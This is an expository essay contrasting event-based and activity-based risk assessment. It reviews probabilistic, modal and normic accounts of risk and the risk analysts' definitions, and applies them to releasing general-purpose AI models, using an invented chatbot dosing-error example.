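# Event-based and activity-based risk assessment for general-purpose AI

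## Two ways to speak of risk, and general-purpose AI

Risk assessment is the attempt to work out in advance what harm might occur, how likely it is and how bad it would be. It can be applied to an event or to an activity. *Event risk* is the risk that a specified unwanted event occurs or that a specified unwanted state of affairs exists. *Activity risk* is the risk that doing something carries. Suppose a company is deciding whether to sell access to an AI model it has built. Its safety staff might ask how high the risk is that the model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, which is a question about event risk. They might also ask how risky it would be to offer the model to the public for a year. That is a question about activity risk, and it covers whatever harm may follow, including harm from pathogens. The labels "event-based" and "activity-based" refer to this distinction, which philosophers,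 risk analysts and lawyers draw under several names.

The two answers can differ. The pathogen risk may be tiny while the year on the market is still risky, because customers will use the model for fraud or follow its bad medical advice. The pathogen risk may also be high even if the company never sells access, since a thief could copy the model or an employee could misuse it.

English does little to keep the two apart. "The risk of a plane crash" and "the risk of offering the model" have the same form, yet nobody fears the offering itself. Hasegawa, Ohara and colleagues (2016), in *Frame Integration, Head Switching, and Translation*, studied sentences with the verb "risk", most of them from a 100-million-word collection of British English, and sorted them by what the verb brings to the fore. In "She risked her life by going to Iraq" it is a valued possession, and in "He risked losing his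 life savings" it is a harm. In "He risked leaving the security of his home" it is the action, and here the sentence leaves nearly everything unsaid: a hearer cannot tell what the man might lose or suffer. "I wouldn't risk waiting for her" makes sense only to someone who can guess that she is always late and the seats will go. "Releasing this model is risky" has the same gap. It delivers a verdict and leaves the listener to supply the harms. (The linguists' scheme fits a developer imperfectly in one respect. It defines the harm as one that befalls the person who acts, whereas a pathogen would mostly kill people who had no part in the release.)

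The noun "risk" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) gives five common meanings, including an unwanted event and the cause of such an event. People use the first meaning when they call lung cancer one of the major risks for smokers, and the second when they call smoking a major health risk, which leaves the disease implicit.

### What philosophers take risk to belong to

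Much of the recent philosophical debate concerns event risk. *Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) explicitly limits itself to this kind of risk, and considers judgements such as "Given our evidence, the risk of a plane crash is very low". It treats propositions, which are true or false, as the primary bearers of risk, so the risk of a crash is the risk of the proposition that the plane crashes. This has the advantage of covering facts that are already settled but unknown to the person assessing the risk. For example, someone about to drill into the wall of a 1970s house in Western Australia may wonder about the risk that it contains asbestos, and a juror may wonder about the risk that the defendant is innocent.

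Ebert and colleagues then mention another kind of judgement, such as "Drilling into this wall is risky". They set these judgements aside, while granting that they are important for understanding how risk bears on decisions. That is a fair way to limit a paper, but it also limits where the result can be applied. A theory about the risk of propositions, such as "The wall contains asbestos", does not yet cover the risk of drilling into the wall, because drilling is an activity and cannot be true or false.

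The distinction between event risk and activity risk differs from a similar one drawn by Broncano-Berrocal. *Luck as Risk* separates the risk that an event will occur (non-relational) from the risk an agent faces with respect to an event (relational). For example, Jane is at serious risk of death because she is playing Russian roulette, and Max risks losing a chess game because he has left his king unprotected. Relational risk connects Jane to a specified event, her death, rather than to her playing, so it is not activity risk, even though she and Max are both doing something. A person asleep in a city where a pathogen has escaped is at risk of infection without doing anything, and a company's release of a model may be very risky while nobody at the company is at much risk. Both of Broncano-Berrocal's senses therefore belong to event risk, and the relational sense also specifies who is at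 risk.

Writers still switch from activities to events, often within a sentence or two. Broncano-Berrocal supports a thesis about the likelihood of events by remarking that *playing* with five bullets in the revolver is riskier than playing with one. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine calls juggling dynamite risky and explains this by the high probability of a single "risk event", getting killed. In *Reverse-Engineering Risk*, O'Sullivan and Mace (2024) start with a woman considering a marathon and list pulled muscles, damaged kidneys, raised cortisol and death from cardiac arrest. They then suppose that death worries her most and discuss only that. This switch is harmless with dynamite or a revolver, because one harm is far greater than the others. It is less clearly harmless with the marathon, because a runner who is satisfied that her heart is safe still knows nothing about her kidneys.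 Offering an AI model to millions of strangers is much more like the marathon, because no single harm outweighs the rest.

### Probability, severity and expected harm

Probability, in the sense that matters most here, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a proposition. Ebert and colleagues hold that every risk judgement involves such a body of evidence, typically the speaker's own, even when the speaker does not mention it. A laboratory test on a flake of plaster can change the probability that the wall contains asbestos without altering the wall. Similarly, further testing can change the probability that an unchanged model will help someone make a pathogen.

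The probability a person assigns also depends on which evidence they count. O'Sullivan and Mace cite a medical review that found between 0.6 and 1.9 sudden cardiac deaths per 100,000 marathon runners. Another study they discuss put the rate of cardiac arrest at 0.90 per 100,000 for men and 0.16 for women. A woman who reads only the combined figure can reasonably arrive at a different probability for the same race than one who reads the breakdown by sex.

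Severity is a measure of how bad an outcome would be. Analysts of accidents often use the number of deaths. The standard technical definition of risk combines the two quantities by multiplying them, a usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to an American study of reactor safety in 1975 (the European Union's AI Act also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity). Where an activity has several possible outcomes, the products add up to its *expected harm*:

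expected harm = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + … + pₙ × sₙ

Each p is the probability of an outcome, each s is its severity, and the outcomes are mutually exclusive. In an invented example, releasing a model for a year carries a 1 in 10,000 probability of 1,000 deaths, a 1 in 10 probability of one death, and otherwise causes no deaths. Each of the two fatal outcomes contributes 0.1 deaths to the expected harm, for a total of 0.2. The total does not show that one of these outcomes is a thousand times as likely as the other.

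Some people think that expected harm leaves out something important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected harm is 0.001 deaths in the first case and 0.0005 in the second, so the second is better by this measure. Someone who is especially anxious to avoid large disasters will still choose the first, and it is not obvious that this is a mistake.

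Ordinary speech does not follow the technical definition of risk as probability multiplied by severity. Ebert and colleagues imagine a passenger who might die in a crash or might sit next to an irritating neighbour. By the technical definition, the crash may well be the greater risk. Yet it would be misleading, at best, to tell the passenger that there is a greater risk of crashing than of having an irritating neighbour. They take this as a sign that severity clearly enters judgements about activities but less clearly enters judgements about events. However, *A unified theory of risk* (2024) lists the philosophers Buchak and Gardiner as holding that an event's badness does make it riskier. When discussing an event, it is safest to state probability and severity separately and to call their product "expected harm".

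Actions also have features that neither number captures. Throwing a brick down onto a person differs morally from throwing a brick off a high building without checking who is below, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a calculation of probabilities probably cannot express the difference. The encyclopedia suggests that ethics might do better to look at acts of taking and imposing risks, including who contributes to the danger, with what intentions, and who benefits. Such questions can be answered for a company's decision to release a model, but not for an epidemic described only as an event.

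### Possible worlds and their similarity

Some philosophers explain risk using possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* introduces the idea with a woman working at her desk. Her room is part of a house, the house is part of a city, and so on up to the situation that includes everything, which is the actual world. History could have gone differently; for example, armies that won battles might have lost them. Every complete way things might have gone is another possible world. Philosophers disagree about what possible worlds are, but for thinking about risk it is enough to treat them as complete descriptions of alternatives.

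*Modal closeness* is how similar a possible world is to the actual one. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* quotes the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, who ranks possible worlds by how much would have to change in the actual world to reach them. The essay in The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of a worn-out car. It would break down if one part failed, so the breakdown is close. A great deal would have to change for the essay's middle-aged author to win the Olympic 100 metres, so that win is distant.

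A possibility can be close but improbable, though closeness and probability are easy to confuse because close possibilities are usually probable too. In a fair lottery with n tickets, each ticket has a 1/n probability of winning, which shrinks as more tickets are sold. The world in which a given ticket wins does not become more distant in the same way, because only a few balls need to fall differently, however many tickets there are.

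On the usual view, as Kment describes it in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, judging how similar two worlds are requires weighing different respects of similarity against each other, and the proper weights are a matter of argument. The standard analysis of counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been different, uses the same similarity ordering. On this analysis, "If the company had kept the model private, the outbreak would not have happened" is true if there is no outbreak in any of the closest worlds where the company keeps the model private. Philosophers disagree about whether an event's risk consists in its probability, its closeness, or how little special explanation its occurrence would need.

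### Systems without a fixed use

Most products have a purpose that an assessor can use to identify possible harms. If a program detects skin cancer, for example, a wrong diagnosis is an obvious harm. An assessor has no such starting point for general-purpose AI, a term that covers models and systems that can do many different tasks. *International AI safety report 2025* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists writing, coding, translating languages and generating images among these tasks.

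Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, trace the difficulty to how general-purpose models are built and used. A developer trains a model on a broad body of data. Other people then build applications on it, often after fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular field), and these may be applications that nobody had in mind during the original training. One language model may end up in a clinic, a bank, a school and a software firm, where its errors can range from misdiagnoses to bad market forecasts. Other users may use it to write malware or disinformation. Zanotti and colleagues call such models "multi-hazard systems".

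Experience is of limited help in assessing the risks of general-purpose AI. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days of its launch in November 2022, which left little time to learn from limited use. A cautious developer can begin with a small group, but Zanotti and colleagues point out that some harms may emerge only when a whole society uses a system. People have since had years of practice with chatbots, which helps, but the next model may be able to do things that earlier ones could not. The second International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts produced and which came out in February 2026, describes how models acquire new capabilities as often difficult to predict, "even for developers" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026).

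A developer can ask the event question only about events that somebody has thought of. They can ask the activity question, such as how risky a year's release would be, without listing any harms, but it is far from clear how anyone would answer it without some such list. Still, a developer can reduce risk by changing the activity. Zanotti and colleagues concede that nobody can reduce a hazard that nobody has specified, but a developer can keep a model out of medical diagnosis or limit the number of people who use it at first. These measures may prevent harms that no one foresaw.

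There are three questions to settle. First, what are event risk and activity risk? Second, does either reduce to the other? For example, the risk of offering a model for a year might be nothing more than the risks of certain events, or the risk of one very broad event, that some serious harm results. Third, should assessors of general-purpose AI judge harms one at a time, judge the activity as a whole, or do both?

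## What makes a specified event risky

Philosophers give three main accounts of what makes one possible event a higher risk than another that would be equally bad. Each account has a rule for ranking an event P above an event Q.

### The three accounts

On the *probabilistic account*, the risk of an event is its probability on the evidence. P is a higher risk than Q if and only if P is more probable than Q, given the evidence E:

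Pr(P | E) > Pr(Q | E)

Unlike the technical definition of risk, this rule ignores severity, but the two rank equally bad events in the same order.

On the *modal account*, which Pritchard proposed in 2015, an event is riskier the less the actual world would have to change for it to occur. Event P is riskier than event Q if and only if the closest possible world in which P occurs is closer to the actual world than any world in which Q occurs. Because only the closest world counts, a harm that occurs in one very close world is as risky as one that occurs in a million worlds at the same distance.

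On the *normic account*, which Ebert and colleagues put forward as an alternative, an event is riskier the less special explanation its occurrence would need, given the evidence. When a driver turns the key, hears nothing and says "That's not normal", she means that something must account for the silence, such as a dead battery, and not just that the car usually starts. Martin Smith, one of the three philosophers behind the account, orders possible worlds by how normal they are in this sense. P is a higher risk than Q if and only if, among the worlds that fit the evidence, the most normal one in which P occurs is more normal than any in which Q occurs. As O'Sullivan and Mace point out, the explanation must exist whether or not anyone cares to find it. If a mug looks red but is not, for example, there has to be some reason, such as red lighting.

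The modal and normic rules are easy to confuse because they have the same form, but O'Sullivan and Mace describe two cases in which they give different results. In the first, a woman leaves her office on time to catch a reliable train, and her partner at home wonders whether she has missed it. If she has, the modal risk that she missed it is high because the event occurs in the actual world. The normic risk is still low because, on her partner's evidence, a missed train would need explaining. In the second, a man who cannot digest lactose has eaten a cheese sandwich. On his evidence, a stomach ache would need no explanation, so its normic risk is high. Unknown to him, the cheese was vegan, so the modal risk is low.

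The probability account also measures how large a risk is, which the other two accounts do not. Smith assigns numbers to levels of abnormality, with 0 for the most normal propositions, 1 for the next most normal and so on, but these numbers only rank the propositions, so an event at level 2 is not twice as risky as an event at level 4. Hirvelä, in *Metaphysics of risk and luck*, argues that decision-makers need to know how much riskier one thing is than another. They certainly need to know this to calculate expected harm, because multiplying a rank by a number of deaths gives a meaningless result.

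### Two bombs with the same odds

The modal account is appealing because some harms seem very risky although they are unlikely. The essay in The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of Alex Honnold, who climbed El Capitan without ropes. Honnold was the best in the world at this and had trained for it for a lifetime, so his death was unlikely, but one misplaced foot would have killed him. The climb is a doubtful test of the account, though, because an unlikely death could still have a probability of one in a hundred, which is very high for a day's climbing.

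In Pritchard's better-known example, an evil scientist has hidden a bomb in a populated area, and nobody can find it before it is due to go off. In one version, the lottery bomb, it explodes only if six specific numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next national lottery draw. In the other, the coincidence bomb, it explodes only if three things happen: the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen of England spontaneously speaks a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the odds of an explosion are the same in both versions, one in fourteen million.

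He judges the lottery bomb to be clearly far riskier. The probabilistic account cannot explain this difference, since the probabilities are equal. The modal account can, because only a few coloured balls need to fall differently to set off the lottery bomb, while a great deal about horses, footballers and the Queen would have to change to set off the coincidence bomb. The normic account also ranks the lottery bomb as riskier. Some set of six numbers has to come up, so this one would need no special explanation, but a Polish sentence from the Queen would.

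Ebert and colleagues presented Pritchard's two versions to 105 native English speakers from the United Kingdom. They asked participants which scenario they would prefer if they lived within reach of the bomb, and which had the higher risk of an explosion. Fifty-five preferred the coincidence bomb, 17 preferred the lottery bomb and 33 had no clear preference. However, most judged the risks equal, and only about one in three judged the lottery bomb riskier. Even among the 55 who preferred the coincidence bomb, roughly 38% said the risks were the same.

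The survey therefore supports Pritchard on what people prefer but mostly contradicts him on what they call risky. It is weak evidence on both points because the sample was small and both questions appeared on one page. The text also gave the odds for each bomb, so respondents asked about "the risk of the bomb detonating" could answer by comparing two identical figures. A third of them still did not answer that way, and that is a large share for a defender of probability to dismiss as confused.

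Ebert and colleagues suggest several ways to explain Pritchard's reaction without giving up probability. Six lottery numbers are easy to imagine, whereas the Queen's Polish sentence needs a story around it, and psychologists have found that people tend to rate an event as more probable when they can imagine it easily. A feeling of competence may also matter. Heath and Tversky found that sports fans would rather bet on sport than on pure chance, even when they thought the odds equal. Or people may be reacting to how shaky the figures are. Anyone can work out the odds of a lottery, but the odds for the Queen are a guess, and in work by Goldsmith and Sahlin some people who could only lose or break even chose the bet with the less certain odds. (Others preferred the more certain odds when a loss was improbable, which would favour the lottery bomb, so this explanation could cut either way.)

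The simplest explanation is that readers do not believe the stipulated odds. A bookmaker quoted Ebert and colleagues odds of 5,000 to 1 on a similar football result. If the three coincidences are independent and each has about that chance, the chance of all three is one in 125 billion. The coincidence bomb is then some 9,000 times less likely to explode than the lottery bomb, so Pritchard's verdict also follows from the probabilistic account.

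*A unified theory of risk* contains a reply to explanations of this kind. People usually rely on mental shortcuts when they lack the relevant facts, and they tend to correct themselves when they learn more. But here the intuition persists even though they know the probabilities are equal. Calling the intuition a bias also assumes that the probabilistic account is right, which is the point in dispute. This reply has some force against the appeal to ease of imagining, but much less against the bookmaker, because people don't necessarily believe a probability they are told.

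Legal examples may make a better case against the probabilistic account. *A unified theory of risk* takes two from the literature on evidence, both involving a pedestrian injured by a bus. In the first, nobody saw whose bus it was, but the Blue Bus Company runs 75% of the buses on that street. In the second, the companies share the street equally, and the pedestrian testifies that a Blue Bus hit her; such testimony is known to be 75% reliable. The company is equally likely to be responsible in both examples, yet many people would hold it liable only on the testimony. On the normic account, the difference is that mistaken testimony would need an explanation, such as a lie or an error by the witness. A mistaken verdict based on the traffic figures would need none, because the bus was just one of the other 25%. But reluctance to hold a company liable on statistics alone may be a view about fairness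 rather than risk, in which case the examples don't count against the probabilistic account.

### A third bomb

Ebert and colleagues add a case that supports the opposite conclusion. The bomb is again wired to a lottery, but the six numbers are now drawn from 1 to 99, so the odds of an explosion are roughly one in a billion. That is about 80 times less probable than with the original lottery bomb, and most people would surely call this bomb less risky.

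The modal and normic accounts have trouble agreeing that longer odds make the second lottery bomb less risky. Six balls still have to fall in a certain way, so the explosion is as close as before on the modal account and needs no more explanation on the normic account. Both accounts therefore rank the two lottery bombs as equally risky. They also rank the billion-to-one bomb as riskier than the coincidence bomb, even though the coincidence bomb is stipulated to be far more likely to explode. If the scientist switches to five numbers out of 99, the explosion is still less probable than in the original case but arguably closer, because only five balls have to fall correctly. The modal account would then rank this bomb as riskier than the original.

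This case is harder to explain away than Pritchard's, because the odds of a lottery are known and one set of numbers is as easy to picture as another.

### The asbestos wall

The main objection to the modal account concerns the driller in Western Australia who wonders whether his wall contains asbestos. Ebert and colleagues argue as follows:

1. No possible world is more similar to the actual world than the actual world itself.
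2. On the modal account, the risk that the wall contains asbestos depends on how close the closest world is in which it does.
3. So if the wall actually contains asbestos, the risk that it does is as high as a risk can be.
4. It follows that if the risk is low, the wall contains no asbestos.
5. So nobody can judge the risk to be low without taking it that there is no asbestos.

The first premise is almost undeniable, and the second states the modal account. The problem is the conclusion. The driller asked about the risk because he did not know what was in the wall. Jurors face the same problem when two witnesses have identified a defendant. The modal risk that he is innocent is low if he is guilty and the witnesses are reliable, but maximal if he is innocent, so the jurors would have to decide whether he is guilty before they could assess the risk of a wrong verdict.

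Judgements of high risk do not always have this defect. We can say that a given set of lottery numbers could easily come up without predicting that it will. Judgements of low risk, however, depend on a hidden prediction. Pritchard's judgement that the coincidence bomb is low risk, for example, assumes that the Queen will not speak Polish. If all three coincidences were about to happen, the modal risk of that explosion would be at least as high as the lottery bomb's.

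O'Sullivan and Mace strengthen the objection by adding a neighbour who has the same kind of house and the same evidence, and who is also about to drill. Only the first man's wall contains asbestos. On the modal account, the first man's risk is maximal and the neighbour's is lower, although both ought to take the same precautions.

Hirvelä makes a related point with a lottery of a million tickets. Yen buys 999,999 of them and Triss buys the last one, which wins. Because Yen loses and Triss does not, the modal account implies that Yen's loss was the greater risk. It also implies that buying more than one ticket did nothing to reduce Yen's risk of losing. Almost anyone would say that Triss was at greater risk of losing and that Yen's extra tickets did reduce the risk.

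### Actual risk and reasonable judgement

According to O'Sullivan and Mace, Pritchard replies that the objection confuses the actual risk, which depends on what the world is like, with a reasonable assessment of that risk, which depends on the information a person has. If the wall contains asbestos, the actual risk is maximal, but the driller may still reasonably judge it to be low. People often make reasonable mistakes of this kind about objective features of the world.

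This answers the complaint that the account makes assessment impossible, but it does not make the assessment useful. In a 2023 rejoinder, which *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* quotes at length, Smith imagines someone advising the driller to go ahead as long as the risk of asbestos is low. On the modal account, this means going ahead as long as there is no asbestos in any close world. The actual world is one of the close worlds, so if the driller cannot reasonably judge that his own wall is free of asbestos, he cannot reasonably judge that the risk is low, and the advice does not help him. If he can reasonably judge that his wall is free of asbestos, he does not need to think about other worlds, and so, in Smith's phrase, "risk effectively collapses into truth".

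This problem seems hard to avoid. The driller wants to be able to say that asbestos is unlikely, and to act on that, while admitting that it may be there. Pritchard's distinction allows him to be excusably wrong about the risk, but it does not allow him to do this.

One could measure closeness from the driller's evidence instead of from the actual world. O'Sullivan and Mace note that this would give up the objective notion Pritchard set out to capture. Such an account could handle the wall, but it would still rank the two lottery bombs as equal.

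Grossi (2025) argues in *Are all truths maximally risky?* that everything true is maximally risky. One argument relies on the idea of safety. A person who has just been shot was not safe from being shot, whatever the evidence suggested beforehand. If being "safe from" something means that it happens in no close world, and "risky" is the opposite of "safe", then whatever happens was risky. An objection to this conclusion about risk would also apply to the claim that the person was not safe, which seems plainly correct.

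In Grossi's other argument, a bad jumper stands at the edge of a stream. He would fall in if he jumped, and he does jump, so there was a high risk that he would fall in, even if he thought himself an excellent jumper. Grossi generalises this into the rule that if Q would happen were P to happen, and P does happen, then the risk of Q is high. P and Q can be the same proposition, since any proposition would be true if it were true, so the rule makes every true proposition high risk. To make this easier to accept, Grossi describes John, who has lived for more than a month in a house with enough nuclear waste under the garden to kill anyone who stays that long. John is surely at high risk of dying from radiation. Since the waste is what will kill him, the risk that there is waste in the garden can hardly be low.

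A further principle takes Grossi from "high" to "maximal". Two propositions carry the same risk if each would be true if the other were. Suppose the radio reports that a terrorist is posting bombs, and the terrorist is in fact Ted Kaczynski. The risk that a suspicious parcel comes from Kaczynski is then the same as the risk that it comes from the terrorist in the report. On the standard logic of counterfactuals, any two true propositions meet this condition, so all true propositions carry the same risk. They include truths of logic, which carry the highest possible risk.

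These arguments show that there is a coherent notion of risk on which whatever happens was maximally risky, but they are less convincing as evidence that people have this notion in mind. Readers of John's story know about the waste, so on their evidence both the waste and John's death are highly probable. The probabilistic account therefore also explains why both risks seem high to them. The story would be a fair test only if readers judged the risk from John's position, and from there it may well seem low. Grossi concedes that people find the conclusion implausible partly because they usually reason about probability or about the evidence they have, as the driller also has to do.

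### Whether closeness or normalcy can guide a decision

Yang, who defends the probabilistic account, argues more generally that modal risk gives nobody a separate reason for concern. The bombs illustrate why someone might think so. A woman who lives near the lottery bomb would gladly pay to replace the 49-number draw with the 99-number draw, because she would be about 80 times less likely to die. It is unclear what she should pay for a change that made the explosion more far-fetched without changing its probability. Defenders of closeness can cite the 55 people in the survey who preferred the coincidence bomb at the same stated odds, though those people may have doubted the odds and so been responding to probability.

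*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* argues more broadly against using either closeness or normalcy to make decisions, partly because of how much a person has to know. To judge how close an outcome is, she must compare it with other possibilities and with the actual world, about which she may know little. To judge how normal it is, she must rank explanations by how special they are, and nobody has said how to do that. The problem is worse in abnormal circumstances, where an abnormal event may need no special explanation and a normal one may need one. Assigning a probability, or a range of probabilities, requires no such ranking.

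O'Sullivan and Mace hold nearly the opposite view about which judgements are easy. They return to the woman who is thinking about a marathon and has no symptoms of heart disease. To find her probability of cardiac arrest, she would need figures for people sufficiently like her, including how many of the runners who died had no symptoms, and she would have to combine them correctly. They think she can judge normalcy with a moment's reflection, because her death would need explaining, perhaps by an undetected heart condition, and so the risk is low. They are right that most people do not calculate, but a rough probability also takes only a moment, and "well under one in ten thousand" is enough for most runners.

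The other part of the case is that the modal account always counts a radical transformation as a low risk, because a transformed world is by definition very different from the present one. Electricity and the computer, for example, each transformed the world. The paper mentions people who worry that AI threatens human existence, and who would hardly be reassured to hear that the risk is low because the outcome would be so different from today's world.

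This objection to Pritchard is a little hasty. The lottery bomb would kill many people and greatly change the city, yet he counts the explosion as close because only a few balls have to fall differently to bring it about. He evidently measures closeness by how much has to change for the event to occur, and a small change can start a large transformation. The objection works better against anyone who measures distance by how different the whole resulting world would be.

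A companion argument does not depend on that point. If two possible harms are equally probable and equally severe, but one is more distant and less normal, that one is the smaller risk on the modal and normic accounts. It may still count as the smaller risk if it becomes slightly worse, in which case someone who always chooses the smaller risk will accept the worse harm at the same probability. If she does this often enough, she can expect to end up with more harm. A probabilistic rule that also weighs severity never recommends such a trade. This seems to be the strongest practical reason to keep probability, at least for people who have to make many decisions.

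### More than one notion of risk

Since every account gets some case wrong, several philosophers conclude that "risk" has more than one legitimate meaning. Ebert and colleagues sketch a pluralism of this sort with two members, probabilistic and normic risk. They leave out modal risk because of the asbestos wall. They also credit the normic account with supporting checklist reasoning, the inference that a total risk is low because each listed way for harm to occur has a low risk. On their view, the third of respondents who rated the lottery bomb as riskier may have made no mistake. They may have been answering a question about normalcy. (*A unified theory of risk* has a single measure instead, which combines how close the harmful worlds are with how large a share of all worlds they make up.)

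Hirvelä objects that this pluralism includes no rule for choosing between the two notions. If a risk can be high on one notion and low on the other, and nothing determines which notion applies, the view makes no definite predictions.

O'Sullivan and Mace try to supply the rule by asking what people need the concept of risk for. They answer that it helps people avoid bad outcomes when they are uncertain, and that different decisions call for different notions of risk. On their account, normic risk is the core notion, which applies when one person makes a single decision for herself. Probabilistic risk is peripheral and applies when someone decides for many people or on many occasions. Modal risk is more peripheral still and applies in contexts where nobody's evidence matters. For example, if an undetected asteroid is heading for Earth, there is a sense in which the risk of a collision is high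 even though nobody has any reason to expect one.

The core of O'Sullivan and Mace's account is its least convincing part. They support it with the example of a runner who has a 50% chance of having inherited a parent's heart condition. They estimate, for illustration, that 0.05% of runners with the condition die of cardiac arrest during or just after a marathon, compared with 0.001% of all runners. They call 0.05% still reasonably low and argue that normic risk guides her better, because her family history means a fatal cardiac arrest would not need special explanation. But on their own figures her probability of dying is about 0.025%, some 25 times the rate for all runners. A probabilist can tell her about this higher risk and also that she would very probably survive.

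Their case for probability in the periphery is much stronger. A member of Edinburgh's council has to decide whether the city should hold a marathon with 10,000 runners. Each runner's death would be abnormal, so on the normic account the risk that some runner dies is low too. Yet at one death per 100,000 runners, the probability of at least one death is about 0.1, and the council has to plan for it. One review they cite found that 88% of runners who survived a cardiac arrest had been treated with an automated defibrillator at the scene, compared with 35% of those who died. A councillor can use such figures to decide whether to buy defibrillators, but knowing that each death would need explaining does not help her decide.

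In *Against the Odds*, Helmreich and Pritchard argue that courts should understand risk modally when they judge care. They imagine two bus companies whose brakes fail in rare weather. Both have the same low probability of an accident on any ride, and both are almost certain to have accidents over the years. One company secretly welcomes the accidents because they drive customers to its safer car service. The other refuses even to hear researchers who think they can fix the brakes at no cost. Neither company is taking care, yet both could meet a legal test that weighs the probability and severity of harm against the cost of prevention. The example shows that probability leaves out something important about how a company behaves. It is less clear that probability leaves out anything about the risk of an accident, which is the same for a passenger on either company's buses.

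So pluralism may be right about ordinary speech and still settle little about decisions. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* excludes the rival notions from a normative theory of decision-making. O'Sullivan and Mace are more generous, but they still think anyone who decides on behalf of a large population, as a company with millions of users does, should use probability.

### A wrong dose from a chatbot

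An invented case shows how the accounts disagree about an AI harm that is improbable but would occur if only a little were different. A parent asks a chatbot how much of a liquid medicine to give a feverish toddler. The right answer is 1.5 millilitres. A language model builds its reply a few characters at a time, usually picking each piece by a weighted random draw. Suppose there is a one-in-ten-million chance that the reply omits the decimal point and the parent reads "15". The specified event is that the chatbot gives this parent the tenfold dose as its answer tonight.

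On the probabilistic account, the risk is very low, and it falls a hundredfold if the developer cuts the error rate to one in a billion.

On the modal account, the risk is high even if the probability of the error is one in a billion, because only a single draw has to come out differently. To lower the risk, the developer would have to make the error more far-fetched, for example by adding a separate program that checks every dose against a medical table, so that two unrelated things have to go wrong. Hirvelä considers it an advantage of the modal account that people who use it are led to measures of this kind. A probabilist would also welcome the second program, but would want to know how often it fails. If the chatbot is in fact going to drop the decimal point tonight, the modal risk is already maximal, though nobody at the company can know it.

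On the normic account, how risky an event is depends on what the person assessing it knows. A tester who has seen the chatbot get this dose right every time, and knows nothing about random draws, would need an explanation for an error, so for her the risk is low. The risk is less certain for an engineer who knows about the draws. Chance alone could produce the wrong dose, as it does a lottery result. But lottery numbers are all equally probable and some set has to come up, whereas almost every draw here gives the right dose. *A unified theory of risk* treats the decay of a uranium atom within a year as perfectly normal, although the chance is one in billions. By that standard the wrong dose is normal too, and the engineer should call the risk high even if the two agree on the probability.

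The disagreement matters more when the event is broader. Suppose ten million parents ask the question in a year, and one reply in ten million is wrong. The probability that at least one parent gets the wrong dose is then about 63%. On the other two accounts, however many parents ask, the risk that at least one gets the wrong dose is no higher than the risk for the parent whose wrong answer would be closest or most normal. On either account, the risk is the same whether the error rate is one in ten million or one in a billion, although for this developer the first rate means about one wrong dose a year and the second about one a century.

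## What makes an activity risky

A wrong dose is only one possible result of a company offering a chatbot to the public. Even with a perfect theory of how risky that event is, the company would not know how risky it is to offer the chatbot. Some risk analysts avoid this problem by starting from the activity.

### The risk analysts' definition

O'Sullivan and Mace quote a 1996 speech by a risk analyst named Kaplan about one of the first committees of the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional body. Kaplan recalled that the committee worked on a definition of "risk" for four years and then gave up, suggesting that authors choose their own definitions and explain them clearly.

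A later committee, led by Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, wrote a glossary for the Society for Risk Analysis (2018). The glossary still offers seven definitions of risk, but it introduces them all with the same idea. Risk is defined in relation to the consequences of a future activity, such as the operation of a system, for something that people value, and at least one possible outcome has to be undesirable. The fullest definition describes risk as the "uncertainty about and severity of the consequences of an activity".

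Aven's textbook chapter *What is risk?* defines the risk of an activity over a specified period as the combination of its consequences, for example for health, the environment or property, and the uncertainty about what those consequences will be. In *A conceptual framework for risk assessment and risk management* (2010), Aven explains that "severity" covers size, extent, scope and other measures of magnitude.

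The period needs more care than it may seem to. Logan, Aven and colleagues, in *The role of time in risk and risk analysis*, distinguish the time over which an analyst observes the activity, which they write as τ, from the time after each event for which the analyst counts consequences, η. With C for the consequences, U for the uncertainty and α for the activity, they write:

Risk = (C, U), for α over τ, with consequences counted for η

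The brackets group the two components of risk and do not indicate multiplication. The length of either period can change the result a great deal. A longer τ makes a hurricane more likely to strike a coastal town within that period. A longer η includes later deaths from the loss of power or clean water. For Hurricane Maria, which hit Puerto Rico in 2017, Logan and colleagues report either 534 or 1,654 excess deaths, depending on how many months after the storm are counted. A company that sells access to a model for one year needs both periods too, because malware that a customer writes with the model near the end of the term can do damage for years.

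The probability of a single event leaves out much of this. For example, "The probability that the model helps someone make a pathogen this year is 1 in 10,000" leaves out how many people would die and how good the evidence is. Logan and colleagues want a description of risk to include the knowledge behind it and a judgement of how strong that knowledge is. In a podcast from the University of Stavanger (2025), Aven gives commercial flying as a favourable case, with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.5 deaths per million flights based on extensive data. He would treat a scenario differently if analysts put its probability below 1% based on weak evidence and questionable assumptions.

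The glossary also distinguishes risk from any measure of it, such as expected deaths per year or per 100 million hours of exposure. The Society for Risk Analysis considers expected consequences informative only for large populations and for individual risk. This position seems sensible, but if no measure is the risk itself, two analysts who agree on every figure can still disagree about which activity is riskier, and the definition does not resolve their disagreement.

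### Activities that nobody undertakes

*What is risk?* allows the activity to be "real or thought-constructed", so an activity can be risky even if nobody ever carries it out, while the event it would cause may be improbable.

Suppose a company has trained a model with weak safeguards and will probably keep it private. Its safety staff put the chance of release at 10%, and the chance that a release would cause serious harm at 20%. The probability of serious harm through release is then:

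Pr(release) × Pr(harm | release) = 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

This 2% is the risk of an event, on the probabilistic account. The risk of releasing the model depends on the 20% chance that release causes harm and on how bad that harm would be, but not on how likely the company is to release it. If the directors become more reluctant and the chance of release falls to 1%, the probability of harm through release falls to 0.2%, but releasing the model would be just as risky as before.

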